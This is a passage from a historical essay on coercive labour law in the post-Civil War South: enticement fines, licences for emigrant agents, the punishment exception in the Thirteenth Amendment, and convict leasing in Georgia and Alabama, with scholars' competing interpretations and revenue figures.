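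| Outcome | Fine 10% higher, from the abstract | Fine 10% higher, from the full paper's estimates | Fine doubled, from the full paper's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharecropper's yearly chance of moving (17% on average) | 12% lower | About 3% lower | About 30% lower |
| Daily farm wage (83 cents on average) | 1 cent lower | About 0.1 cent lower | 0.6 to 1 cent lower |
| Gain in earnings with experience | 0.6% a year lower | About 0.6% lower after ten years | About 4% lower after ten years |

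Fines varied enough between states and years to make the last column a realistic comparison. The finding on moves is the largest but the least certain, because it rests on one county where the fine changed only twice. Anything else that discouraged sharecroppers from moving in those years could have produced it. The wage estimate draws on eleven states, and wages fell in the year a fine rose, not before. This estimate probably understates what sharecroppers lost, because the wage figures are for hired labourers of both races, few of whom had contracts long enough for the law to matter.

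### Licences for recruiters

Enticement laws protected planters from neighbours who might hire away their workers, but employers in other states also wanted Black workers. Railways, mining companies and planters further west hired emigrant agents, who travelled through the South recruiting people and often paid or advanced their train fares. In 1866 Governor James Orr of South Carolina warned that Black emigration would turn thousands of productive acres into "dreary wilderness".

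States responded by requiring emigrant agents to buy licences that few could afford. Georgia charged $100 for each county in 1876 and raised the fee to $500 a year later. The new fee was more than two and a half times the average American's annual income, according to *Was the African American Great Migration Delayed by Outlawing Emigrant Agents?* (Prentice, Kónya and Prentice, 2018). North and South Carolina each set a fee of $1,000 a county in 1891. None of these laws included a test of an agent's honesty or competence. In Montgomery, Alabama, anyone who handed out a newspaper urging people to leave the city counted as an emigrant agent.

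Georgia's courts upheld the licences in 1877, but Alabama's struck them down in 1882 and North Carolina's did the same in 1893. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law in *Williams v. Fears* (1900). Georgia's best-known agent, R. A. "Peg Leg" Williams, had brought the case after his arrest for working without a licence. The Court reasoned that Georgia was taxing the business of hiring people for work elsewhere and that the workers were still free to go. Alabama and North Carolina brought their laws back in 1903.

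A licence law deprived workers of information and a train fare, though it gave no planter a claim to any particular person. It could also weaken the bargaining position of those who stayed. When agents were recruiting in Georgia in the winter of 1899 to 1900, some planters found that their remaining tenants demanded higher wages and lower rents. Bernstein (1998) argues in *The Law and Economics of Post-civil War Restrictions on Interstate Migration* that agents played a key role in Black migration and that the ruling in *Williams* harmed millions of people.

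### Did the licences keep people in the South?

The conflicting court rulings created a natural experiment by leaving some states with a working licence law and similar neighbours without one. Prentice and colleagues compared Georgia with Alabama, and South Carolina with North Carolina. They followed individual Black men from one census to another and checked whether migration changed differently in the state that kept its law.

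They found no statistically significant effect. Migration out of Georgia rose by 7 percentage points relative to Alabama. In South Carolina it fell by 6.4 points relative to North Carolina, but with fewer than 600 men in each comparison, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the licences were harmless. Its standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of 4.

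*Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration from the Carolinas, 1870-1900* (Trudeau 2026) repeated the Carolinas comparison with 54,461 observations and did find an effect. South Carolina's licence reduced the chance that a Black man left the state by 3.5 percentage points and the chance that he left the South by 2.2 points. When the comparison was limited to counties along the border between the two states, the effect on leaving the state disappeared, and the effect on leaving the South shrank to 1.4 points but remained significant.

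The larger sample solves the problem of precision, but both studies still had to treat 1880 to 1900 as a single period because fire destroyed the 1890 census records. South Carolina had no licence law until 1891. North Carolina passed a restrictive election law in 1889, and many Black residents left in response. Prentice and colleagues estimate that North Carolina lost 7.0% of its Black population to migration in the 1880s and South Carolina lost 1.7%. In the 1890s, the figures were 6.6% and 5.0%. The gap between the states was therefore much wider before the licence laws than after them, and Trudeau's method may attribute some of the earlier migration to the licence.

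Other obstacles could explain why so few people went north. Northern employers could hire European immigrants, and many preferred to. They also did not always offer Black workers more than Southern employers paid. One railway builder in Michigan offered $8 a month with board when a North Carolina railway was paying $20 with rations.

### Competition or coercion

Economists who emphasise competition argue that planters could not avoid bidding for workers. *Quotation of the Day* (2017), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reproduces Stanley Lebergott's account of landowners in the older cotton states, who had to raise wages and crop shares because workers were leaving for Texas and Arkansas. Robert Higgs thought the licence laws did little except drive agents underground. Gavin Wright wrote that the South "was not a prison" and pointed out that farm wages in different Southern states were closer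 to one another than to Northern wages, as one would expect if workers could move within the region.

W. E. B. Du Bois had called it "an armed camp for intimidating black folk". The historian William Cohen argued that contract laws, vagrancy arrests, convict labour and the practice of working off fines combined to create a system of involuntary servitude that no single law created by itself. A worker who was legally free to accept a better offer might still fear arrest on the road.

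Jennifer Roback's work helps reconcile the two positions. In a 1984 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), she rejected the common belief that white people's private prejudices, acting through the market, were enough to keep Black workers down. She saw the labour laws as an attempt to enforce a cartel. Planters as a group gained from low wages, but each could profit by offering slightly more, so they needed the state to punish those who did. On this account, the laws are evidence of strong competition, though their existence doesn't show how well they suppressed it.

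The laws probably reduced workers' movement without stopping it. In Trudeau's data, between 13% and 37% of Black men, depending on the state, left their home state during the 1870s, so the laws did not tie everyone to plantations. But if Naidu is right, higher fines made sharecroppers noticeably less likely to move, so competition did not make the laws entirely ineffective. The effect on wages was small, about 1% when a fine doubled.

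These estimates cannot measure the whole system that Cohen described. Naidu compared higher fines with lower ones, and the migration studies compared states with and without licences. All of these places also had vagrancy laws and white violence, so the comparisons miss any harm common to all of them. The total harm from coercion could therefore be much larger than 1% of wages.

Casual labourers could often change employers within weeks, so Wright's evidence on wages describes them better than sharecroppers. A planter's hold on a sharecropper was partial and lasted one contract year at a time. The Black men in Naidu's Arkansas sample moved about once every six years on average. Naidu estimates that sharecroppers would have moved about once every eight years if the fine had been doubled.

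## The punishment exception in the Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, allows involuntary servitude "as a punishment for crime", and a Mississippi sheriff who hired out a vagrant was carrying out a criminal sentence. Thomas Jefferson had written an early version of this exception in 1784, in a plan for governing the western territories. Woodward-Burns (2025), in *For the Punishment of Crime*, traces the wording from Jefferson's plan through the state constitutions.

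Jefferson's draft would have banned slavery and involuntary servitude in the new western states after 1800, except for people "duly convicted to have been personally guilty" of a crime. Congress did not adopt it. In July 1787 Nathan Dane of Massachusetts put a similar clause into the Northwest Ordinance, the law for the territory north of the Ohio River. Dane's version took effect at once and shortened Jefferson's condition to "duly convicted".

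### Indentures and convict labour in the Old Northwest

The ordinance did not free the slaves already in the territory. The territory's first governor, Arthur St. Clair, who owned slaves himself, interpreted another article of the ordinance as protecting existing contracts of ownership, and Congress accepted this view.

Settlers also acquired new workers through indentures, contracts that bound a person to serve someone for a set period. Because the worker had supposedly agreed to the contract, the service did not count as *involuntary* servitude. In 1804 the legislature of the Indiana Territory allowed indentures for life and let masters keep servants' children until adulthood. It later allowed officials to presume that a free Black person was a slave or an indentured servant, and Congress did not intervene against any of these measures.

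Indiana ended Black indenture in its constitution of 1816, and its supreme court upheld the ban, but Illinois moved more slowly. The Illinois constitution of 1818 barred anyone from introducing slavery "hereafter", which did not affect existing owners. It also let salt works keep hiring slaves, most of whom came from Kentucky. Masters could keep servants' sons until twenty-one and daughters until eighteen, the same ages Mississippi chose for its apprentices in 1865. In 1820, thirty-three years after the ordinance, 1,107 of the 2,784 Black residents of Illinois and Indiana were still slaves. Illinois did not fully abolish slavery until the 1840s.

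These masters relied on supposed consent and old contracts, so they did not need the punishment exception. State governments used it to make convicts work, and most of those convicts were white. Ohio authorised hard labour as a sentence in 1815 and put prisoners to work on the Ohio Canal. From 1835 it leased some of them to private businesses. The prison soon made a profit, and in 1839 its directors endorsed longer sentences to get more labour out of each man.

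By the Civil War, states had ratified fifteen constitutions with a punishment exception. Some changed the wording. *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* (Wallenstein, 2016) quotes Iowa's 1857 constitution, which said "there shall be no slavery in this State" and allowed involuntary servitude as a punishment in a separate clause. Kansas did much the same in 1859.

### How the Senate chose the wording

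In December 1863 Representative James Wilson, who had sat in Iowa's constitutional convention, proposed a federal amendment that banned slavery "forever" and, like Iowa's constitution, allowed a punishment exception only for involuntary servitude. Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, a leading abolitionist, wanted no exception, and his version declared everyone equal before the law, "so that no person can hold another as a slave". The Senate Judiciary Committee preferred the language of the 1787 Northwest Ordinance.

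Sumner objected to the punishment exception on the Senate floor in April 1864. He said the old words implied that "men may be enslaved as punishment of crimes". He thought they might have suited an age when some places sentenced criminals to slavery, but not an amendment to abolish it. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, the committee's chairman, replied that he might not have chosen the words himself, but they would achieve the amendment's purpose, and he could not see why Sumner was "so pertinacious about particular words". Jacob Howard of Michigan defended them as "near and dear" to the people of the old Northwest and said no court could misunderstand them.

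The record does not fit well with Michele Goodwin's account of the exception as a slaveholders' bargain. In *The Thirteenth Amendment's Punishment Clause* (Goodwin, 2022), she writes that senators from slaveholding states fought for a compromise that would let slavery continue, and that John Henderson of Missouri, a slave owner, co-wrote the exception. Henderson did help write the amendment, but the exception's wording came from an antislavery ordinance, and senators from Illinois and Michigan defended it. Kentucky's senators spent the debate on other demands, such as compensation for owners and a ban on Black citizenship. Kentucky and Delaware, both slave states, then refused to ratify the amendment.

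The amendment needed ratification by twenty-seven states, and because three Northern and border states had rejected it, at least five had to come from the former Confederacy. White Southerners soon saw how they could use the punishment exception. While South Carolina's convention was debating the amendment in 1865, a delegate pointed out that the exception would let a state bring back "the condition of slavery" through its criminal law. John T. Morgan, a former Confederate general, publicly urged a law allowing judges to sell Black offenders "into bondage again". The journalist Sidney Andrews, who reported both remarks, also heard from a Georgian who expected most counties to support such a law once the troops had left.

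### Does the exception cover slavery?

The amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude, "except as a punishment for crime", shall exist. Grammatically, the exception might apply to both or only to involuntary servitude.

Armstrong (2012), in *Slavery Revisited in Penal Plantation Labor*, argues that the punishment exception applies only to involuntary servitude, not to slavery. She relies on the rule of the last antecedent, under which courts normally attach a qualifying phrase to the words immediately before it. On this reading, a state may force prisoners to work but may not make slaves of them. She accepts that most prison labour is lawful but argues that some is close enough to slavery to be unconstitutional.

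Howe, by contrast, in *Slavery as Punishment* (2009), reads the exception as covering slavery as well as involuntary servitude, and the sentence is easier to read his way. If a café's notice said "Neither wine nor beer, except with a meal, may be sold here", most customers would expect to be able to order wine with dinner. The amendment's exception likewise comes between a joint subject and its verb, and nothing ties it to involuntary servitude alone. Drafters who wanted the narrower meaning expressed it clearly, as Iowa's had. Louisiana's present constitution prohibits slavery and involuntary servitude, "except in the latter case as punishment for crime".

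Woodward-Burns thinks people in the 1780s and 1790s probably understood the Northwest Ordinance to allow convict servitude but not convict slavery. Part of his evidence is a 1796 reprint that summarised the article as "No slavery is permitted". This is weak evidence, because a four-word summary would probably have left out the exception whatever the exception meant.

Howe uses his reading to criticize originalism, the theory that judges should apply the meaning a text had for the public when it became law. He does not want courts to act on it. In 1865 the public knew that slavery involved whipping and other severe abuse. If the exception permits slavery as a punishment, Howe reasons, a consistent originalist would have to let states treat prisoners the same way, despite the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. He expects most originalists to refuse. Justice Antonin Scalia,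 the best known of them, had already said he would not vote to allow whipping or branding even if the original meaning of the Eighth Amendment allowed them.

Howe also argues that no member of Congress offered a different meaning while the amendment was passing. Sumner's objection supports this argument, because he read the words the same way and disliked them for that reason. But Trumbull and Howard never said whether they agreed with Sumner's reading, only that the wording was familiar and good enough. Less than three years later, Congress had to be more specific.

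### The sale of Richard Harris

On 8 December 1866 a sheriff in Annapolis, Maryland, offered a Black man named Richard Harris for sale at the courthouse door. A court had convicted Harris of larceny and sentenced him "to be sold as a slave" for six months, according to the newspaper notice reprinted in Childs's *Except as Punishment for a Crime* (2020). The buyer had to pay in cash. Later that month the sheriff advertised the sale of two more Black men and two Black women for one or two years.

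The charges against the five included taking a hog, a bushel and a half of wheat, and a pair of boots. The five were sold for between $27 and $50 each, and the money went to the sheriff and the county. Elijah Rockhold paid $34 for a year of Harriet Purdy's labour, or less than $3 a month. Freed people working for wages in South Carolina at the time generally earned $8 to $12 a month.

Maryland's 1864 constitution had abolished slavery, with its own exception for punishment. The sales took place under an 1858 statute that required courts to sell "free negroes" as slaves for two to five years if they stole goods worth $5 or more. The statute did not cover slaves at first, but after emancipation it applied to every Black person in the state. By the time of the sales, it also conflicted with the Civil Rights Act because it applied only to Black offenders.

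Sumner read the notices to the Senate on 3 January 1867. He said he had feared in 1864 that the exception might extend beyond ordinary imprisonment "to cover some form of slavery". Five days later John Kasson, a Republican from Iowa, presented them to the House of Representatives. He believed few members had realised that, in the sentence abolishing slavery, they had "made provision for its revival under another form".

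### Kasson's reading

Kasson argued that the sales were unconstitutional anyway. He said the amendment allowed servitude only when officers of the law carried out the sentence themselves, as with hard labour in a state prison, and that "no such thing as selling a man into slavery" could exist under the Constitution.

He introduced a bill to enforce this reading. Its text, in the Quill Project's archive of constitutional debates, stated that the Constitution recognised no involuntary servitude "except to the law and to the officers of its administration". Anyone who sold a person, ordered or took part in such a sale, or held a person so sold would face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The House also considered a resolution on the amendment's "true intent and meaning", which the archive also reproduces. The resolution required officers of the law to keep immediate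 control of prisoners, "to the exclusion of all unofficial control".

Kasson would have let the state hold prisoners, command them, take what they produced and recapture them if they escaped (powers of ownership 1 to 3 and 5), but not transfer them to someone else (power 6). A prison could still have been brutal, but no private employer could have bought or rented its inmates.

Childs rejects the distinction between public and private servitude, arguing that when Kasson condemned "unofficial subjection" to slavery, he implied that there was an official kind. Cesare Beccaria, the Italian reformer whose ideas on punishment Jefferson admired, had openly described penal servitude as slavery and recommended it as a stronger deterrent than death. The distinction still mattered in practice, although Childs is right that public custody does not guarantee decent treatment. A private buyer who had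 paid for six months of Harris's labour had every reason to get as much work out of him as possible in that time, and no reason to care whether he could work afterwards.

According to *Mass Incarceration, Convict Leasing, and the Thirteenth Amendment* (Pope, 2019), Kasson's campaign succeeded in the House, which passed a measure that would have outlawed convict leasing even under laws that did not mention race. The Senate postponed the measure as Republicans turned their attention to Black voting rights.

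### Punishment or profit

Pope builds on these events to argue that the Republicans who framed the amendment believed it still protected convicts from any servitude whose real purpose was something other than punishment, such as raising money for the state, enriching private employers or subjugating Black workers. He says the view that a conviction removes all protection came from former slave owners and their Democratic allies. In his account, that view prevailed because white paramilitaries overthrew Reconstruction, and courts later assumed it had always been accepted.

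The phrase "as a punishment" gives Pope some textual support, because selling a man to raise cash is not obviously a punishment. The House vote shows that Kasson was not alone. Republicans also worried about more than individual owners. Carl Schurz, who toured the South after the war, reported that white Southerners no longer considered a freedman the property of one master but treated him as "the slave of society". According to Legal History Blog's *Pope on Class and the Original Meanings of the 13th and 14th* (2026), Pope has since argued that this idea was central to the framers' thinking.

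His evidence is much better for 1866 and 1867 than for 1864, when the Senate chose the wording. Howard recommended the exception because the Northwestern states knew it well, and their experience of it included prisons run for profit. In 1854 Ohio had authorised its penitentiary to lease convicts to the highest bidder. If the exception had never covered servitude for revenue, Ohio had been violating its own constitution for years. More likely, most Republicans gave the matter little thought in 1864 and worked out their position once Southern states began to exploit the wording.

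This also weakens Howe's use of later history. Southern states leased convicts for decades with almost no constitutional challenge, and he treats this as confirmation of what the public had understood in 1865. But many Republicans disputed that understanding in 1867. The later silence came after the people most likely to object had lost power, so it is weak evidence of what the words originally meant.

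### Woody Ruffin and the "slave of the State"

In 1871 a Southern court explicitly called a convict a slave. The convict, Woody Ruffin, was serving a sentence in the Virginia penitentiary when the state hired him out to work on the Chesapeake and Ohio Railroad. An act of April 1870 let the governor hire out able-bodied convicts with terms of ten years or less. That July, in Bath County, Ruffin killed a guard named Lewis Swats while trying to escape. Swats worked for the railway's contractors, and no state officer was in charge of Ruffin at the time.

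A jury in Richmond, far from the scene of the crime, convicted Ruffin of murder, and he was sentenced to hang. His lawyers appealed on the ground that Virginia's bill of rights entitled him to a jury from the neighbourhood of the crime. The Supreme Court of Virginia ruled in *Ruffin v. Commonwealth* that the bill of rights protected free men, not convicted felons, who had only the rights that statutes gave them. The court called such a prisoner a "slave of the State", a phrase that later judges and scholars have often quoted.

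The only question before the court was where the jury should come from, so it did not decide that the Thirteenth Amendment allows slavery as a punishment. The phrase is better evidence of how Virginia's judges thought about prisoners than of what the amendment means. The U.S. Supreme Court has since rejected the idea behind it, holding repeatedly that a convicted felon does not lose all liberty.

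The judges' treatment of Ruffin's custody mattered more for convict leasing than their use of the word "slave". To apply the rules for penitentiary inmates, they held that he was still in the penitentiary "in the eye of the law", although he was on a railway in a distant county under a contractor's guard. Kasson's rule depended on the difference between a prisoner held by the state and one held by a private employer, but the reasoning in *Ruffin* allowed a state to hand a prisoner to a private employer and still claim custody of him.

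### Was a convict a slave?

Woodward-Burns argues that convict servitude was, and still is, legally distinct from slavery. A convict could not be sold as chattel, conviction did not in itself mean a lifetime of labour, and his children were free. Woodward-Burns considers it a mistake to call convict leasing "slavery by another name", because the distinction protects convicts. A prisoner who is bound to service only for a term can object when someone tries to sell him or extend his bondage, but if the law treats him as a slave, it is hard to say what a state may not do to him.

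Goodwin sees the same distinction as a way of hiding what happened. She reads the exception as explicit permission for slavery, which gave it a place in the Constitution after its supposed abolition, and she calls forced labour in modern prisons "slavery 2.0". Childs similarly calls the exception the main legal means by which states re-enslaved Black people.

The Maryland sales are a problem for Woodward-Burns, because a court ordered the sale of convicts and called them slaves. According to Childs, Indiana, Ohio and Illinois had similar provisions for auctioning Black offenders as late as 1864. If so, even the states Woodward-Burns studied did not always keep the two categories apart when the offender was Black.

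His point about children is better supported, since under these laws a convict's status did not pass to the next generation. Most sentences also had an end date. Whatever the Maryland court called it, Harris's six months would probably not count as slavery under the strict modern test described earlier, which requires control with no end in view.

A convict could be subject to most of an owner's powers during his sentence. Virginia held Ruffin for a term and transferred him to a contractor, who commanded him, took the benefit of his work and employed an armed guard to stop him from leaving. The record of his appeal does not describe how the contractor punished prisoners. Of the seven powers, only the claim to children was clearly missing. "Convict servitude" is the more accurate legal name for this condition, but the term does not imply that it was mild.

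The competing readings lead to different results in three kinds of case:

| Reading of the exception | Selling a convict, as in Maryland | Leasing convicts to a private employer | Hard labour in a state prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe's account of the original meaning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Armstrong | Banned as slavery | Banned if it amounts to slavery | Usually allowed |
| Kasson | Banned | Banned if the employer has control | Allowed |
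| Pope's account of the Republican view | Banned | Banned if the purpose is profit or revenue | Allowed as genuine punishment |
| Woodward-Burns | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

Kasson's rule would have been the easiest to enforce, because a court would only have to find out who was guarding the prisoners. To apply Pope's rule, a court would have to find out why a legislature had passed a law, and a legislature that wanted revenue could always say that it wanted to punish crime.

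### When activists began to blame the amendment

The historian Daryl Michael Scott rejects the belief that the exception led to the mass imprisonment of Black Americans. In *Convict Slavery in America*, a summary of a book in progress, he calls forced prison labour slavery, unlike Woodward-Burns. But he argues that this "convict slavery" developed alongside chattel slavery from colonial times, that most of the people subject to it were white at first, and that the amendment neither created it nor determined its later course. In Bunk's *Untangling the 19th Century Roots of Mass Incarceration*, Rebecca McLennan likewise points to a vast system of forced penal labour in the North before the Civil War.

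Ida B. Wells and Mary Church Terrell, who campaigned against convict leasing in the nineteenth century, compared it with slavery but did not blame the amendment, according to JSTOR Daily's *Race, Prison, and the Thirteenth Amendment*. Few people outside the prisons protested when states replaced leasing with work on public roads and farms. In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Daryl Michael Scott*, Scott traces the modern argument that blames the amendment to Lee Wood, a California prisoner who read the text with other inmates in the 1960s. The activist and scholar Angela Davis later mentioned the idea in passing, and Ava DuVernay's documentary *13th* brought it to a much larger audience in 2016.

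This may well be the history of the modern movement, but the concern is older. Sumner raised it before the amendment passed, and in 1866 Representative John Farnsworth complained that Southern states were "reducing these men to slavery again as punishment for crime". Scott is right, though, that these critics did not want to abolish prison labour. Sumner and Kasson both assumed that states would keep sentencing people to hard labour in prison.

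### Would different wording have stopped convict leasing?

The exception gave Southern officials a defence when anyone called forced labour unconstitutional, but they may have behaved the same way without it. Ohio had leased convicts for decades under a punishment exception in a ban on slavery, and Southern states did not need the Thirteenth Amendment to give them the idea.

Wilson's version banned slavery without exception, so it would have made Harris's sentence indefensible. But a state could have complied by calling the sentence involuntary servitude instead of slavery and renting the prisoner out on the same terms.

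Sumner's version had no exception for crime, but it also did not mention involuntary servitude. A state might have argued that a leased convict was not a slave and so was outside the amendment. The omission could have done more harm to workers held for debt or under labour contracts, who were not legally slaves either. Their lawyers were able to challenge those practices in the twentieth century because the amendment as adopted banned involuntary servitude.

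Maryland's new constitution of 1867 banned slavery with no exception for crime. Like Sumner's wording, it left open whether a prisoner at forced labour counted as a slave. Davidson (2025) argues that present campaigns to remove punishment clauses from state constitutions will end forced prison labour only if lawsuits and changes in government accompany the new wording.

The House resolution on the amendment's "true intent and meaning" would have declared void any court order that put a convict under private control. It set no criminal penalties, so prosecutors could not have charged anyone under it. But if Congress had adopted it, a leased prisoner could have cited it in court to challenge his transfer. Georgia began leasing its convicts in 1868.

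## Convict leasing

On 11 May 1868 Georgia's military governor, General Thomas Ruger, leased one hundred Black prisoners for a year to William Fort, a railway contractor. Fort paid the state $2,500 and took charge of feeding, housing and guarding them. In the following years, every former Confederate state except Virginia replaced its penitentiary with some form of leasing. Virginia hired out prisoners such as Woody Ruffin but kept its penitentiary open.

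Northern states also sold prison labour, but their contracts usually let an outside foreman direct the work while a warden and state guards kept control of discipline. As Adamson (1983) explains in *Punishment after Slavery*, Southern states signed over custody of prisoners as well as their labour. State officials often had no legal power to supervise the work in the camps or the prisoners' health.

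### Why Georgia gave up its penitentiary

Georgia opened a penitentiary at Milledgeville in 1817. It lost money in most years, and in 1853 its keeper offered to lease the whole prison from the state. The legislature refused to give up control. Georgia was rich enough to cover the losses, and the prison was small, with only 245 people in December 1860, most of them white. Slaveholders punished slaves themselves, so the state courts tried few Black defendants.

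Union troops burned the penitentiary in November 1864, and the state treasury had $44,750 in usable money at the end of the war. Emancipation increased the number of people under the courts' jurisdiction by more than 77%, and early in 1866 the legislature passed a broad vagrancy law. The penitentiary received 2,631 prisoners between 1866 and 1880, compared with 1,952 in the previous forty-eight years.

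Legislators considered going back to whipping and hanging, which appalled many Georgians. They also considered a new prison at Stone Mountain, where convicts would quarry rock for the state, but had no money to build it. In December 1866 they authorised the governor to lease the prisoners. Governor Charles Jenkins preferred to repair the old prison, so the state signed no lease until the army had replaced him with Ruger.

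The number of prisoners rose before leasing began, and the early leases earned the states very little. Both facts fit poorly with the common view that Southern states invented leasing to replace slave labour. In 1869 Georgia gave all 393 of its prisoners to the railway builders Grant, Alexander and Company for nothing. Republicans supported leasing in several states, and in Louisiana all but one of the twenty-five Black legislators voted for it. Their governments had little money and wanted to spend it on schools and railways. Leasing passed to the lessees the cost of imprisoning people whom these governments had the power to convict but could not afford to hold.

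Poverty was only one reason states leased convicts. Prisons filled partly because legislatures had aimed the criminal law at freed people, and white politicians kept their states poor by resisting taxes that might have paid for services to Black residents.

Adamson calls leasing a "functional replacement for slavery", but he accepts that Republican governments first adopted it because they lacked money. In his account, leasing became a deliberate policy when the Democrats regained power in the 1870s. They also widened the criminal law. Mississippi punished the theft of property worth more than $10, including a pig, with up to five years of hard labour. Its convict population rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 at the end of 1877. Georgia made stealing a hog a felony in 1875, and within two years its convict population had grown from 432 to 1,441.

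### From arrest to the mine

In Alabama, the state leased out people convicted of felonies, while each county made its own deals for those convicted of minor offences. In 1908 a judge in Shelby County sentenced a young Black man named Green Cottenham to thirty days for vagrancy. Fees extended the term to almost a year, according to Carmack (2020), and the county leased him out at $12 a month.

County prisoners had to pay the costs of their own arrest and trial, and most could do so only by working longer, as the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* explains. The Equal Justice Initiative's *A Different Kind of Slavery* puts the pay of prisoners in Alabama's mines at 30 cents a day. At that rate, a prisoner with $60 in costs, a figure assumed here for illustration, would have to work for:

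$60 ÷ $0.30 a day = 200 days

Working six days a week, he would need almost eight months to pay the costs, on top of his original thirty days.

Cottenham was one of more than forty men whom Shelby County sent to the Pratt Mines near Birmingham that year. Douglas Blackmon's *Slavery by Another Name* lists some of their offences from the jail log. Nearly half were there for jumping a freight train, one man for gambling, one for adultery and one for "assault with a stick".

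Employers bid for prisoners, although political connections helped. Joseph E. Brown, a former governor of Georgia and later a U.S. senator, obtained a hundred convicts for his coal mines in 1874 at $11 each, a dollar more than anyone else had offered. In Tennessee, Arthur Colyar was a leading Democrat and the general counsel of the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company (TCI). He arranged for the company to lease every convict in the state for $101,000 a year.

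The lease fixed the price and the term, and required the employer to provide food, clothing, shelter and medical care. Georgia's 1869 contract also promised humane treatment, but the state had almost no means of enforcing it. John Darnell, the head of the penitentiary, complained that the contractors had sent him only one report on deaths, escapes and numbers, and that he did not know how many prisoners they held. In 1872 the legislature dismissed the whole prison staff except Darnell's successor, who became the only inspector.

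From then on, the lessee's employees controlled the prisoner's life. Mining companies in Alabama built their own prisons beside the pits, and railway contractors kept men in cages that rolled along the track. Lessees relied on armed guards and dogs instead of walls to prevent escape.

Some lessees subleased their prisoners instead of working them directly. Jones Hamilton made a fortune in Mississippi by subleasing convicts to railways and plantations. Subleasing made it even harder to find out where a prisoner was. In 1874 the president of Louisiana's penitentiary board said that the state's convicts might be "at the bottom of the Mississippi for all I know".

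Lessees paid the state treasury for state prisoners and counties for county prisoners. Alabama had earned nothing from leasing until 1875, when its warden, John Bass, sorted convicts into three classes by strength and skill and charged a monthly price for each class. The state made $11,000 to $12,000 in the first year. County governments soon negotiated their own leases, which let them earn money from convicting vagrants instead of paying to jail them.

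### Who the prisoners were

Most leased convicts were Black men. In Georgia in 1878, 1,122 of 1,239 convicts (91%) were Black. By 1900 the state was leasing 2,258 people, and Ehsan's *Convict Leasing in the South* puts the share of Black men at about 90% and of Black women at another 3%. Mississippi held 259 Black and 105 white prisoners in 1869, before the Democrats' new theft law.

Alabama's convict population grew from 374 in 1869 to 1,878 in 1903 and 2,453 in 1919, according to the encyclopedia entry *Convict lease*. In 1896 Black people were 87.5% of the state's convicts and 44.8% of its population, according to the Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021). On these figures, Black residents were between eight and nine times as likely as other residents to be state convicts, and the ratio was almost the same in 1914.

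The few white convicts usually had safer work. Mississippi kept all its white prisoners inside the penitentiary while it sent Black prisoners to plantations and railways. No white convicts worked in Tennessee's mines. Adamson quotes a Florida camp overseer who wrote that one could send a Black man to prison "on almost any pretext".

Georgia held 34 Black women in 1878, less than 3% of its convicts. Women worked on the railways alongside men and often slept in the same stockades. Guards and overseers told a Georgia legislative committee in 1870 that women on the railways were stripped and whipped in front of men. In 1883 a convention of Black Texans condemned chaining male and female convicts together. After 1888 Alabama sent all its women prisoners to the state penitentiary at Wetumpka, and many did forced labour on state-run farms. Counties elsewhere hired out women with minor convictions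 as field hands and domestic servants.

States leased children too. Mississippi's prison roll in 1882 included 70 convicts aged between 12 and 18, according to figures from the writer George Washington Cable. Ida B. Wells quoted his figures in an 1893 essay, which Abolition Notes reproduces as *The Convict Lease System*.

### What employers paid

Lease prices varied widely. The table converts them to a monthly price per prisoner, excluding the lessee's spending on food and guards.

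| Lease | Terms | Price per prisoner per month |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, May 1868 | 100 prisoners for a year for $2,500 | $2.08 |
| Georgia, second lease of 1868 | 100 prisoners for a year for $1,000 | $0.83 |
| Georgia, 1869 | All 393 prisoners for no fee | $0 |
| Georgia, 1876 | All prisoners for twenty years for $500,000 | About $1.70, at the 1878 population |
| Alabama, 1888 | All able-bodied state prisoners for ten years | $9 to $18.50, depending on ability |
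| Shelby County, Alabama, 1908 | County prisoners | $12 |

Georgia leased convicts for far less than the $8 to $12 a month that freed people had earned in South Carolina just after the war. Three companies shared the Georgia lease of 1876, and their owners included prominent politicians.

Leasing convicts benefited Georgia financially even at a low price. The state collected $25,000 a year under the 1876 lease and rarely spent more than $10,000 a year on its convicts. At pre-war costs per prisoner, running a penitentiary would have cost about $49,000 a year, so leasing left the state about $64,000 a year better off.

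Adamson reports that Mississippi, Georgia, Tennessee and Florida each received between $40,000 and $100,000 a year under the Democrats. The contract price may overstate what Mississippi collected. In a review of *One Dies, Get Another*, the historian Matthew Mancini's book on leasing, the economist Brinkley (1999) writes that lessees in Mississippi and Louisiana usually paid nothing.

### Did leasing supply 73% of Alabama's revenue?

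Brinkley's review also contains the best-known statistic about convict leasing, that it provided 73% of Alabama's total revenue in 1898. Digital History's *Convict Lease System* (2019) repeats the claim in nearly the same words and gives no source.

The Alabama archives calculated from the state treasurer's reports that convicts provided between 2% and 7% of state revenue from the 1870s to 1895. The share peaked in 1918, at 25.0% of all state funds, or 40.4% of the general fund alone. The reports contradict the claim that the share reached 73%, since no year between 1896 and 1929 came near that figure.

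Lease prices lead to the same conclusion. In 1896 there were 1,710 state prisoners in the mines. If every one of them had earned the state the top price of $18.50 a month, the total would have been about $380,000 a year. That would be 73% of Alabama's revenue only if the state took in about $520,000 a year, but its revenue averaged more than $6 million a year between 1911 and 1914. The original figure may have been 7.3%, with the decimal point lost in copying, although that is a guess.

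The Equal Justice Initiative reports that prison labour earned Alabama $1 million in 1912, about a third of the state's revenue. That share is also too high if it refers to all state revenue, since $1 million was about a sixth of average annual revenue in those years.

Even the 25% for 1918 exaggerates how much the state gained. The convict department transferred $2.1 million to the treasury that year, but its net profit for the four years ending in 1918 was only $2.6 million, or 9% of state revenue over that period. By 1918 the state was running mines itself, so the transfers probably included money it had to spend on producing coal. These figures exclude what counties earned from their own prisoners, so they understate how much local officials depended on leasing.

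### How many prisoners died

Sixteen prisoners died in Georgia's first year of leasing, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Convict Lease System*. That would be 16% of the first hundred prisoners Fort leased, but he leased another hundred within two months, so the death rate may have been closer to 8%.

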